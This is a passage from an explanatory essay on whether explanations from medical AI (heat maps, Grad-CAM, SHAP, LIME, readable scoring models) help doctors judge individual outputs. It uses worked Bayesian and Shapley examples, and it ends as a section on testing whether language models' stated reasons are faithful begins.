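An output with an odd explanation has about a 31% chance of being wrong (40 out of 130), roughly three times the overall rate of 10%. Most of these outputs are still right, so a doctor who rejected all of them would correct 40 mistakes and make 90 new ones. A sensible explanation lowers the chance of error only to about 7% (60 out of 870), so it should raise her confidence in the output only from 90% to about 93%. Any confidence beyond that is false assurance, and she could be falsely assured about 60 of the model's 100 mistakes because they come with sensible explanations.

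The usefulness of the explanations also depends on what she would have done without them. Suppose she takes a careful second look whenever the chance of error is above some limit. If her limit is 5%, she rechecks every case with or without explanations, so they make no difference. If it is 20%, she would have rechecked none without explanations, but now she rechecks the 130 cases with odd ones, where she might catch up to 40 mistakes. If it is 8%, she would have rechecked all 1,000, but now she skips the 870 with sensible explanations, which saves her a lot of time but lets 60 mistakes through. That might be acceptable for a slow-growing and easily treated condition, but it might not be for melanoma.

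The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × (share of wrong outputs with such an explanation ÷ share of right outputs with such an explanation)

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and its explanations look odd for 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Before the doctor reads an explanation, the odds that the output is wrong are 1 to 9. An odd explanation raises them to 4 to 9, because odd explanations are four times as common for wrong outputs as for right ones. A sensible explanation lowers them to 2 to 27, because sensible explanations are two thirds as common for wrong outputs (60%) as for right ones (90%). If explanations looked odd equally often for right and wrong outputs, reading them would not help the doctor judge whether an output was right,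 even if every explanation accurately described how the model reached it.

Fluent writing can bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a language model's explanations look odd for only 2% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones. After a sensible explanation, the chance of error is 9.9%, barely below the 10% she started with. These explanations would probably reassure her more than the clumsier ones in the table, although they contain much less information about whether the output is right.

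The same arithmetic shows why advocates care so much about disagreements. Suppose that when the doctor and the model disagree, the model is wrong 40% of the time. With the ratios from the table, an odd explanation raises this to 73% and a sensible one lowers it to 31%, so the explanation can now determine whom she should believe. But this assumes that she judges the explanation independently of her opinion about the mole. If the explanation looks odd to her mainly because it supports a diagnosis she has already rejected, she is counting her own opinion twice.

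Readers may also fail to use the information they have. In the talk that the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported, Ghassemi cited *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which found that people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. The formula described the model exactly, so an inaccurate explanation can't account for the missed errors. The participants were estimating apartment prices, though, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

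### The comparison with drugs

Sceptics still have to say what doctors should base their confidence in a model on, if not its explanations. Many compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Lack and colleagues adopt the philosopher Alex John London's argument that well-designed clinical studies justify using a drug, whether or not anybody knows its mechanism, and that the same should apply to AI.

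Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that this was false. Babic and colleagues warn how persuasive a good story can be, pointing to the many medical practices that doctors adopted and later had to abandon.

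Babic and colleagues also note that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely instead on the FDA's approval and the scrutiny of other experts. They think medical AI can earn trust in a similar way, and they want regulators to ask for more clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Requiring explanations instead could restrict developers to models that a simple function can imitate, which may reduce accuracy in tasks such as image recognition.

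Trials of both drugs and medical AI measure average benefit, while the doctor has to judge one case. A trial can show that lithium helps patients on average without showing that it will help the next one, and doctors prescribe it anyway. This limitation therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between medical AI and drugs, though something else might.

Lack and colleagues observe that people learn how far to trust a machine from experience, as when a washing machine keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. A doctor can often see whether a drug is working and stop it if it isn't, but a dermatologist gets little feedback of this kind on moles that the model labels harmless. Nobody sends them for biopsy, so a missed melanoma may not come to light until much later, perhaps in another clinic.

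Doctors also know something about when a drug is suitable. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the patient's condition and can look up who took part in the trials, so she can notice if her patient is much older than the participants. With a black box, she may have no idea which facts about a patient affected the output. Lack and colleagues reply that users should ideally know in which kinds of cases a model is more likely to be wrong, but that the way to find out is to measure its performance. This seems right, if incomplete, since a developer can report that a model does worse on dark skin without explaining any of its outputs.

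The most important difference between a drug and a model is that a model's output can contradict the doctor's diagnosis. When it does, the model's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use, because difficult cases are likely to be overrepresented among disagreements. The developer could measure how often the model is right when dermatologists disagree with it. This would be a better guide, but it would still be an average, the same for every disputed mole.

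To judge a single output better than the AI's average accuracy allows, a doctor needs something that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. An explanation might, but she can't tell by reading it, however sensible it looks. Somebody has to collect many outputs, establish which were wrong, and count how often the explanations looked odd to doctors for the right outputs and for the wrong ones. The drug comparison therefore gives her no reason to ignore information about the individual case, but it does give her a reason to ask for evidence that the information works. Doctors would expect the same evidence for a blood test. If it came back abnormal in 40% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, they would need both figures to interpret a result.

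## The case for partial explanations and for readable models

Some authors accept much of what the sceptics say about post-hoc explanations but still don't want doctors to rely on validation alone. Hatherley and colleagues think an imperfect explanation can be well worth having. Rudin thinks developers should build readable models so that nobody needs a separate explanation.

### What an imperfect explanation can do

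The philosophers Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a black box works and can't reliably reveal when it uses a shortcut. They also accept that knowing how a model reached an output doesn't show that the output is true. But they argue that people treat the black-box problem as one problem with one solution, and so overlook that post-hoc explanations help with part of it.

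One argument for partial explanations compares AI with human experts, whose explanations are often inaccurate too. A dermatologist may say that she recognised a melanoma by its border when she recognised it at a glance and found the reason afterwards. Her colleagues still listen to her, but probably mainly because they trust her training and record, and they can question her further. If her stated reasons don't reflect how she reached the diagnosis, they may be a poor guide to whether it is right. The comparison makes it seem inconsistent to demand perfect faithfulness only from machines, but it doesn't show that unfaithful reasons, from people or machines, help anyone catch a mistake.

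Hatherley and colleagues say the same about overconfidence and bias, which human explanations also encourage. They add that designers can reduce these risks, for example by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before the AI's advice appears. Those measures might work just as well if the AI gave its advice without an explanation.

Their more distinctive claim is that post-hoc explanations can give doctors a "functional understanding" of a black box. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. In this sense, a dermatologist understands the mole model if she can say what label it would give the same mole with an even border, or at half the size. She doesn't need to know what any of its parameters do, just as a driver can know what the brake pedal does without knowing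 how brakes work. The explanation doesn't have to be literally true either. Like Holm with his ideal gas law, Hatherley and colleagues point out that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are false.

A dermatologist who could predict a model's label for every mole would still not know whether the labels were right. Functional understanding can help her with a single mole if she also has information that the model doesn't use. Suppose she has learned that the label depends heavily on diameter, and old photographs show that this large mole hasn't changed in twenty years. She then has a reason to give the label less weight, because it doesn't take the mole's history into account.

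This understanding may fail in the cases where she needs it most. In the earlier example, the black box responds to rulers, and the simple function imitates it using borders. Rulers and ragged borders usually go together, so a doctor who has learned from the explanations to expect "melanoma" for ragged borders will predict most labels correctly. She will predict the wrong label for a smooth mole that somebody happened to photograph beside a ruler, and the model is likely to misdiagnose that mole. Her surprise at the label could warn her. But if the explanation then marks some slight unevenness in the border, she may decide that the model detected something she had missed.

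Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how, and how reliable it is. They give the example of a manager who rejects an upgrade because it threatens his own role but cites the budget. The lack of money is a good reason to reject it, even though it wasn't his reason. An irregular border is likewise a good reason for a biopsy, even if the model responded to a ruler. They admit that such reasons don't reliably guide action, since the manager would still refuse if the money turned up. A further difficulty is that once the doctor has found that the border is irregular, the border itself justifies the biopsy. The explanation helped her notice a sign but gave her little reason to believe the model.

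The argument most relevant to judging single outputs is that explanations may improve doctors' decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists working with an AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A heat map that reliably had this effect would be worth showing to doctors even if nobody could say why it worked. But Hatherley and colleagues also mention studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made people working with an AI do worse, and they call for more research into when explanations help.

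### Rules short enough to read

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A simple function that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A counterfactual such as "with an even border, the label would have been harmless" can be entirely true without reproducing the model, because it is a much narrower claim. Rudin has to rely on a different objection to such explanations, namely that they leave out too much to be useful.

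Her alternative builds on something doctors already know. Physicians have developed hundreds of points scores, mostly without machine learning. Rudin wants computers to search for the best short rule, which means finding the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases the rule gets wrong + λ × number of conditions in the rule

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty added to a rule's score for each condition. Suppose it is 0.01. A rule with five conditions that gets 15% of cases wrong scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A rule with twelve conditions that gets 12% wrong scores 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, so the program selects the shorter one. An extra condition is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule is hard because there are so many candidates. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding and dropping variables by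 hand in search of a good score.

Short rules make a single output easier to judge. Rudin's main example comes from American courts, where judges use a secret program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If the rule were readable, they could see what it left out and allow for it. A doctor who sees that a score ignores family history can do the same.

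COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, Rudin points out, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. (The figure is about 73% if the mistakes are independent, compared with about 5% for a rule with five entries.)

### Whether readable models are accurate enough

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. This matters because readability would help little if it made models much less accurate. Three if-then rules using age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. In medicine, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as the scores doctors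 already use.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results. With limited data, many different models fit about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. She presents this as a theory about what often happens. It is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

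She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Under a milder version, companies selling a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues expect that the stricter rule would leave very few black boxes in such uses. Companies have a reason to resist, since it is hard to charge for each use of a rule that customers could apply themselves.

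The philosopher Thomas Grote also prefers readable models, but he sees more problems with them. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), he distinguishes models that are simple throughout, such as small decision trees, from neural networks with some readable parts. He doubts that the simple models can compete in medical imaging, where the recent breakthroughs have come from neural networks.

For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are typical fragments picked out from the training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble these prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label. The user can see which comparisons decided the label, and because those comparisons are steps in the model's own calculation, the explanation isn't post-hoc. But a neural network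 still measures the similarity, so the user can't see whether it rated two patches as similar because of their colour, texture or shape.

Grote discusses a model for breast X-rays by Barnett and colleagues, which compares the edges of a lump with prototypes based on radiologists' markings. When a malignant lump was paired with a benign one, radiologists rated the malignant one as more suspicious about 91% of the time, and the model did so about 84% of the time. Grote regards this as close, but he notes that it is unclear how an ordinary neural network would have compared, or whether doctors make fewer mistakes with this model than with heat maps. He also doubts that the approach will extend easily to diseases without well-understood diagnostic signs.

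He also worries, more philosophically, that the line between readable and explained models is blurry. He asks whether it matters if developers build a map of the regions a network attends to into its last layers or add it on top. One answer is that it matters whether changing the map changes the label. If it does, the map is part of how the model decides, but that doesn't make the rest of the network readable.

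Grote responds to the worry about accuracy by arguing that standard tests may overstate how well black boxes perform, because models tuned to one collection of images often do less well on another. A more constrained model might hold up better in a new hospital. But he admits that this is an empirical bet, which better black boxes could prove wrong. If a trade-off remains, he would choose a model that people understand and that behaves predictably over one that usually performs superbly but can fail badly. That preference is reasonable, but it could harm patients whose melanomas only the black box would have caught.

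### The asthma rule

A project on pneumonia shows the value of being able to read a model. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. About 10% of pneumonia patients died. A neural network was the most accurate method, but the researchers decided it was unsafe and used a simpler statistical model instead. According to lecture slides by the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017), they did so because another program in the comparison had produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

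The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner, and both factors lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that had helped them survive.

Ordinary validation would probably not have exposed this problem. If the researchers had tested the rule on further patients from the same hospitals, those asthmatics would have received the same intensive treatment and would also have died less often. Somebody had to read the rule and know enough medicine to object. (A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions might have revealed it too, at the patients' expense.)

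Nobody could read the neural network, but it had learned from the same data, so the researchers had reason to fear that it contained the same pattern. Years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They acknowledge that the more readable methods are often significantly less accurate, and they used a kind of model meant to avoid this, a generalized additive model. In its basic form, it calculates a risk score as a sum of separate contributions:

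score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve or step that the computer learns from the data, and a doctor can look at its graph without considering the others. The graphs revealed that chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower the risk. According to the abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed this in the 1990s because the rule-based program hadn't produced rules about them. Since the contributions are separate, developers can also remove a bad one. The summary of another talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, says that such models are often as accurate as the most complex ones.

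The pneumonia example strongly supports using readable models, but it doesn't fully support Rudin's rejection of post-hoc explanations, because a faithful feature attribution for the neural network would also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. The error was also easy to recognise because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood value, the researchers might have mistaken it for a discovery. The people who caught the error also had time to study the rule without a patient waiting.

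### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A readable model may help much less when a user has to judge one prediction after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants that included the apartment-price experiments Ghassemi cited. Everyone received predictions from models that behaved identically. The researchers varied how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see how it worked or got a black box.

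People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, which Hatherley and colleagues would call functional understanding. But they were no better at following the model when that was beneficial. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at catching its sizable mistakes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect this was because they had too much information to deal with.

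This is a problem for both Rudin and Hatherley and colleagues, because neither a readable model nor functional understanding helped the participants judge the model's predictions. Doctors would bring expertise that these participants may have lacked, but it would be unwise to assume that a readable model protects patients just because a doctor could in principle spot its mistakes.

The asthma researchers were looking for faults in a general rule, whereas the participants were doing another task and had to notice when a particular prediction was wrong. A person who is good at finding faults in a rule could still be bad at noticing wrong predictions.

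### How developers use explanations

Many people who doubt that heat maps are useful to doctors accept that they can help developers, who can study a model for weeks before it reaches a patient. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-rays. Grote thinks heat maps can be very useful for finding glaring shortcuts, although each map covers only one image. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

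*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This inference is sensible but dangerous to build into a medical tool, because the predictions would change if the hospital's chaplains changed their visiting habits, even if the patients were no healthier or sicker.

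During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built neural networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, and some reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated what such networks were responding to. Abgrall and colleagues report that the team used heat maps to find the influential regions, and generative adversarial networks to alter the images in ways that bring out the features separating one class from the other. The altered images can suggest what about a region matters, which heat maps don't show.

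Some of the models relied on the letter that radiographers place beside the body to mark left or right, and on the patient's position. Grote also lists the edges of the image. A model could learn such a shortcut if most of the COVID-19 images came from one hospital with its own style of lettering, much as the Mount Sinai model learned to recognise an X-ray machine.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) set out a routine for this kind of work in their *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a list of what researchers should report when they add explanations to clinical AI. They recommend sorting a model's outputs into true and false positives and negatives, then comparing the inputs that contributed most in each group. If one input dominates the false positives, developers can start by investigating it. The checklist also advises doctors to treat explanations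 "only as an adjunct" in practice.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A letter in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see once a heat map has marked it, but other shortcuts may be harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to collections of images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They knew which cue each model used, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to somebody who didn't know.

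They tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that mattered most for an output. None of the three worked well when the user didn't know about the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. This makes sense for concept activation, because the user has to think of blur before she can test for it. A heat map of feature attributions could mark the background, but a viewer would still have to guess that its sharpness mattered.

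Feature attributions also raised false alarms, indicating that some models relied on a cue when they didn't. A developer who trusted them might spend time removing a shortcut that wasn't there and still miss the real one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare explanation methods on the same problem, says in its subtitle that some of them may be effective. Even so, an audit that finds no shortcut is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

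### From the audit to the patient

Even a successful audit doesn't show that the same heat maps will help a doctor with one patient. The developer can look at many of them. Suppose that a method marks the letter on 60% of X-rays if the model relies on it, and on 20% if the model ignores it, because the method tends to mark sharp edges. Suppose also that, before seeing any maps, people have reason to think there is a 10% chance that the model relies on the letter. A doctor who sees one map with the letter marked should raise this to 25%. A developer who looks at 100 maps can expect about 60 marked letters if the model uses them and about 20 if it doesn't. Chance would rarely shift either number by more than ten, so she can be almost certain which it is. (She does have to know the 20% figure. Otherwise she may mistake the method's fondness for sharp edges for a fault in the model, however many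 maps she looks at.)

The developer and the doctor also need answers to different questions. The developer wants to know whether the model uses the letter at all, which she can find out without knowing which patients had COVID-19. The doctor wants to know whether this patient has COVID-19, and she couldn't tell even if she were certain that the model had used the letter. The label might well be right anyway, as with the moles labelled based on their rulers, so she would have to rely on her own reading of the X-ray.

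The developer can also test her suspicion by erasing the letter from a thousand images and counting how many labels change. If she is wrong, she loses some time. A doctor usually can't run such a test before deciding whether to treat a patient, and if she rejects a correct label because the map looks odd, the patient may go untreated.

A good audit may even make explanations less useful at the bedside. In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, an odd explanation raised the chance of error from 10% to 31%. Suppose developers find the shortcut behind most of these odd explanations and retrain the model. Now 65 outputs are wrong, 5 of them with odd explanations, and 60 of the 935 correct outputs also have odd explanations. The model has improved, but an odd explanation now means about an 8% chance of error, barely above the overall 6.5%. Nearly all the remaining errors come with sensible explanations,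 as in the case of the harmless mole with an irregular border.

Developers sometimes can't remove a shortcut they have found, perhaps because they have too few images without it, but they can still tell doctors about it. A doctor who knows that a model responds to the lettering on one hospital's X-rays can check whether her patient's X-ray came from there, even without a heat map.

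## Do explanations report what the model did?

A heat map can expose a shortcut only if it marks what the model used, which depends on how the software computes the map. Much the same is true of feature attributions and written reasons. Each of these methods produces something narrower than a record of the black box's reasoning, but people tend to read the result as the model's reasons.

### How Grad-CAM colours an image

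Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to make a heat map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with many small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid whose numbers are high wherever its pattern appears. Later layers combine these grids into a score for each possible label.

Suppose the network has given a photographed mole a high score for melanoma. The software works out how much that score would rise if the number in one cell of one feature map went up very slightly, a quantity called a gradient. It does this for every cell and averages the results over each feature map, which gives each map a single weight. It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero. Finally, it stretches the grid over the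 photograph and colours the highest cells red. In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score for melanoma, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, Z is the number of cells in the map, and αₖ is the map's weight.

Imagine a network with only two detectors, one for ragged edges with a weight of 0.5 and one for even skin with a weight of −0.4. In the lower left cell, the ragged-edge map reads 3 and the even-skin map reads 0, so the heat is 1.5. In the lower right cell both read 1, which gives 0.1. In the upper cells they read 0 and 2, and the total of −0.8 becomes zero. The user sees a red patch at the lower left. (A real network has hundreds of detectors, and nobody has labelled any of them "ragged edges".)

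The map supports the modest claim that patterns in the red region pushed the score up. It doesn't identify those patterns, and it hides any evidence against melanoma because negative totals become zero. The grid is also coarse. If it has 7 cells across a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map may not separate a mole's edge from the skin beside it.

Averaging the gradients can even make the map wrong about the model. Suppose a pattern raises the score only when it appears in the left half of the picture. Its average weight is still positive, so the same pattern in the right half turns red although it did nothing to the score. (This can't happen in networks that simply average each feature map and add up the weighted results, because the gradient is then the same in every cell.)

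### Scrambling the model

Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so replacing them with random numbers should change any heat map that reflects what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They illustrate it with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a gradient explanation consists of the parameters w₁ and w₂, so new parameters give a new explanation. In real networks, they randomised all the layers, either at once or step by step, and also single layers on their own. In a companion test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

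*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps didn't depend on the model's parameters or training data. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels and gives a much sharper picture than Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM combines the two.

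The finding about Guided Grad-CAM is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a short paper with the same main title as the original, reports that untrained people used Guided Grad-CAM maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same labels. They could hardly have done this if the maps contained no information about the network. Perhaps the Grad-CAM component carried that information, while guided backpropagation supplied the detail that dominated the comparison of maps.

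*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test by showing that its result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a scrambled one may both yield maps of that object because there is little else to mark. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. The maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper also notes that outside such artificial tasks, nobody knows the correct map.

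So a failed test may partly reflect the images. A passed test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, which can also be true of a badly misleading map. Researchers sometimes conclude more than this from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled its own image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees".

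### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a patch of pneumonia on an X-ray, and researchers can then measure how well the red region of a heat map matches the outline. A common measure divides the area that both cover by the area that either covers. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the score is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. All eight were worse at locating disease than networks trained for that task. Each also failed at least one of the study's criteria, which included whether the heat map changed when the model's parameters were scrambled. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with human experts in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray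 interpretation*. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one might expect from its coarse grid.

These comparisons show whether the map matches the disease, not whether it matches the model. If a network detects COVID-19 from the letter in the corner of the X-ray, a perfectly faithful map would mark the letter and have no overlap with the radiologist's outline. A map that marked the middle of the chest on every X-ray would overlap quite well with an enlarged heart but give the doctor no information about the network. Poor overlap may therefore be due to the network, the map or both.

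A doctor who uses a heat map to find an abnormality needs the highlighted region to overlap with it closely. But the amount of overlap is poor evidence of whether the map shows why the network gave its label. A more direct test is to erase the highlighted region and see whether the network's score drops more than it does after erasing another region of the same size. This test isn't conclusive either, because an X-ray with an erased region is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the score may change for that reason alone.

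### Sharing out a prediction

Feature attributions often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, software from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, treats the model's inputs as the members and the difference between the model's prediction for the patient and a baseline prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from age and from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The baseline risk is 10%. The model predicts 30% with high lactate alone, 20% with old age alone, and 60% with both. The prediction for an old patient with high lactate is therefore 50 points above the baseline, and the software has to divide those points between the two inputs.

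It does so by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging each input's effect. If lactate comes first, it raises the prediction from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. If it comes after age, it raises the prediction from 20% to 60%, or 40 points, so its average is 30. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its average is 20. The screen shows lactate at +30 and age at +20, which together with the 10% baseline make 60%.

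For any number of inputs, the value φᵢ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. Here, |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S take the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is ½ for each group.

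With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so software often estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses a shortcut for particular kinds of model. It also has to fill in the inputs outside each group, usually with data from other patients. The resulting combination of inputs may be medically impossible, but the model's prediction for it still goes into the average.

The values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, even when the output is wrong, so the matching total doesn't confirm the output. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and the patient's lactate is actually normal, the screen still shows +30 and +20. The list also doesn't show how the inputs work together. High lactate alone adds 20 points, old age alone adds 10, and the combination adds another 20. The rule splits those last 20 points equally between the two inputs, so a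 doctor looking at "+30" can't tell that high lactate adds twice as much in the old as in the young.

The numbers depend on the baseline too. Suppose the software compares the patient with an old person with normal lactate, for whom the model predicts 20%. Age now gets 0 points, because both are old, and lactate gets 40. Both lists describe the model accurately, but a doctor who saw only the second might think the model ignores age.

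### Why insulin seemed to raise the risk

Even exact values describe associations that the model uses, which may not be causes of the illness. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* with simulated patients, for whom they had specified what causes what. In their example, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes also causes kidney disease, and it leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Old age causes kidney disease, and both put people in hospital.

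Researchers trained a black-box model to predict kidney disease in 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using age, smoking, blood pressure and insulin prescriptions but not diabetes. It performed well on 100,000 others, giving a patient with kidney disease a higher risk than one without about 80% of the time. But its SHAP values bore little resemblance to the causes of the disease. Insulin, which didn't harm the kidneys in the simulation, ranked as the most important input because it stood in for the missing diabetes diagnosis. Smoking ranked last because it affected the kidneys through blood pressure, which was already an input.

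Older age appeared to lower the risk, the opposite of what was expected, because everyone in the data was in hospital. Old people may be there for many reasons, whereas a young person in hospital is more likely to have something like kidney disease. Using this pattern to make predictions for the hospital's patients was correct, even though it doesn't hold for people in general.

A doctor who rejected the output because "older age lowers the risk" would be reacting to a false alarm. The asthma rule looked just as odd, but alarm was justified because hospitals would have used the predictions to decide who got treatment. Both patterns were real, and whether they were cause for alarm depended on how people would use the model, which no attribution shows.

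Patients could mistake an explanation for medical advice. "Without the insulin prescription, your predicted risk would be lower" is true of this model, but stopping insulin would probably harm someone with diabetes. Carriero and colleagues stress that readable models have the same problem, since a points score learned from these patients would also assign points for insulin. A doctor could see the whole scoring rule and still mistake it for a list of causes.

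### Why methods disagree

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, computes a feature attribution differently. It creates many random variations of the patient's data and runs the black box on each. Then it fits a simple function, usually a weighted sum, to the predictions, counting a variation more if it resembles the patient's actual data. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they are supposed to hold only for patients much like this one.

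The lactate example has only four possible patients. Suppose LIME gives the real patient a weight of 1, the two variations with one value changed a weight of 0.5 each, and the variation with both changed a weight of 0.2. The weighted sum that fits best starts at 0% and adds 34 points for lactate and 24 for age. It predicts 58% for the patient instead of 60%, because a plain sum can't reproduce the extra effect of lactate and age combined.

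The variations are random, so another run may give a different answer. If a short run never drew the variation with both values changed, the best fit would assign 40 points to lactate and 30 to age. Using more variations makes the result steadier, but someone still has to choose how quickly the weight falls as variations become less like the patient, and that choice also changes the numbers.

| How the software explains the same 60% prediction | Lactate | Age |
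|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a young patient with normal lactate | +30 | +20 |
| Shapley values, compared with an old patient with normal lactate | +40 | 0 |
| LIME, with the weights above | +34 | +24 |
| Setting one value at a time back to normal | +40 | +30 |

The model's four predictions describe it completely, yet the methods still disagree because they measure different things about it. Lactate always ranks first in this small example, but with dozens of inputs the order can easily change too. A doctor who sees one list on a screen cannot tell how another method would have ranked the same inputs.

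Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that this kind of uncertainty is built into post-hoc explanation. They conclude, more cautiously than Rudin, that such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument, like hers, applies mainly to explanations meant to copy the whole model. The Shapley values for lactate and age instead answer a narrow question exactly, but they leave out most of the model, and few readers will know which question they answer.

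### Hidden hints in medical questions

When a language model writes out its reasons, nobody can normally compare them with the calculation inside a commercial system. Researchers instead plant a hint in the question. They ask the question with and without it, and if the answer moves to the option the hint favours, the hint is the likely cause. Then they check whether the stated reasons mention it. (The test doesn't apply to the bullet points in Xu and colleagues' mole experiment, because the model that wrote them hadn't made the diagnosis.)

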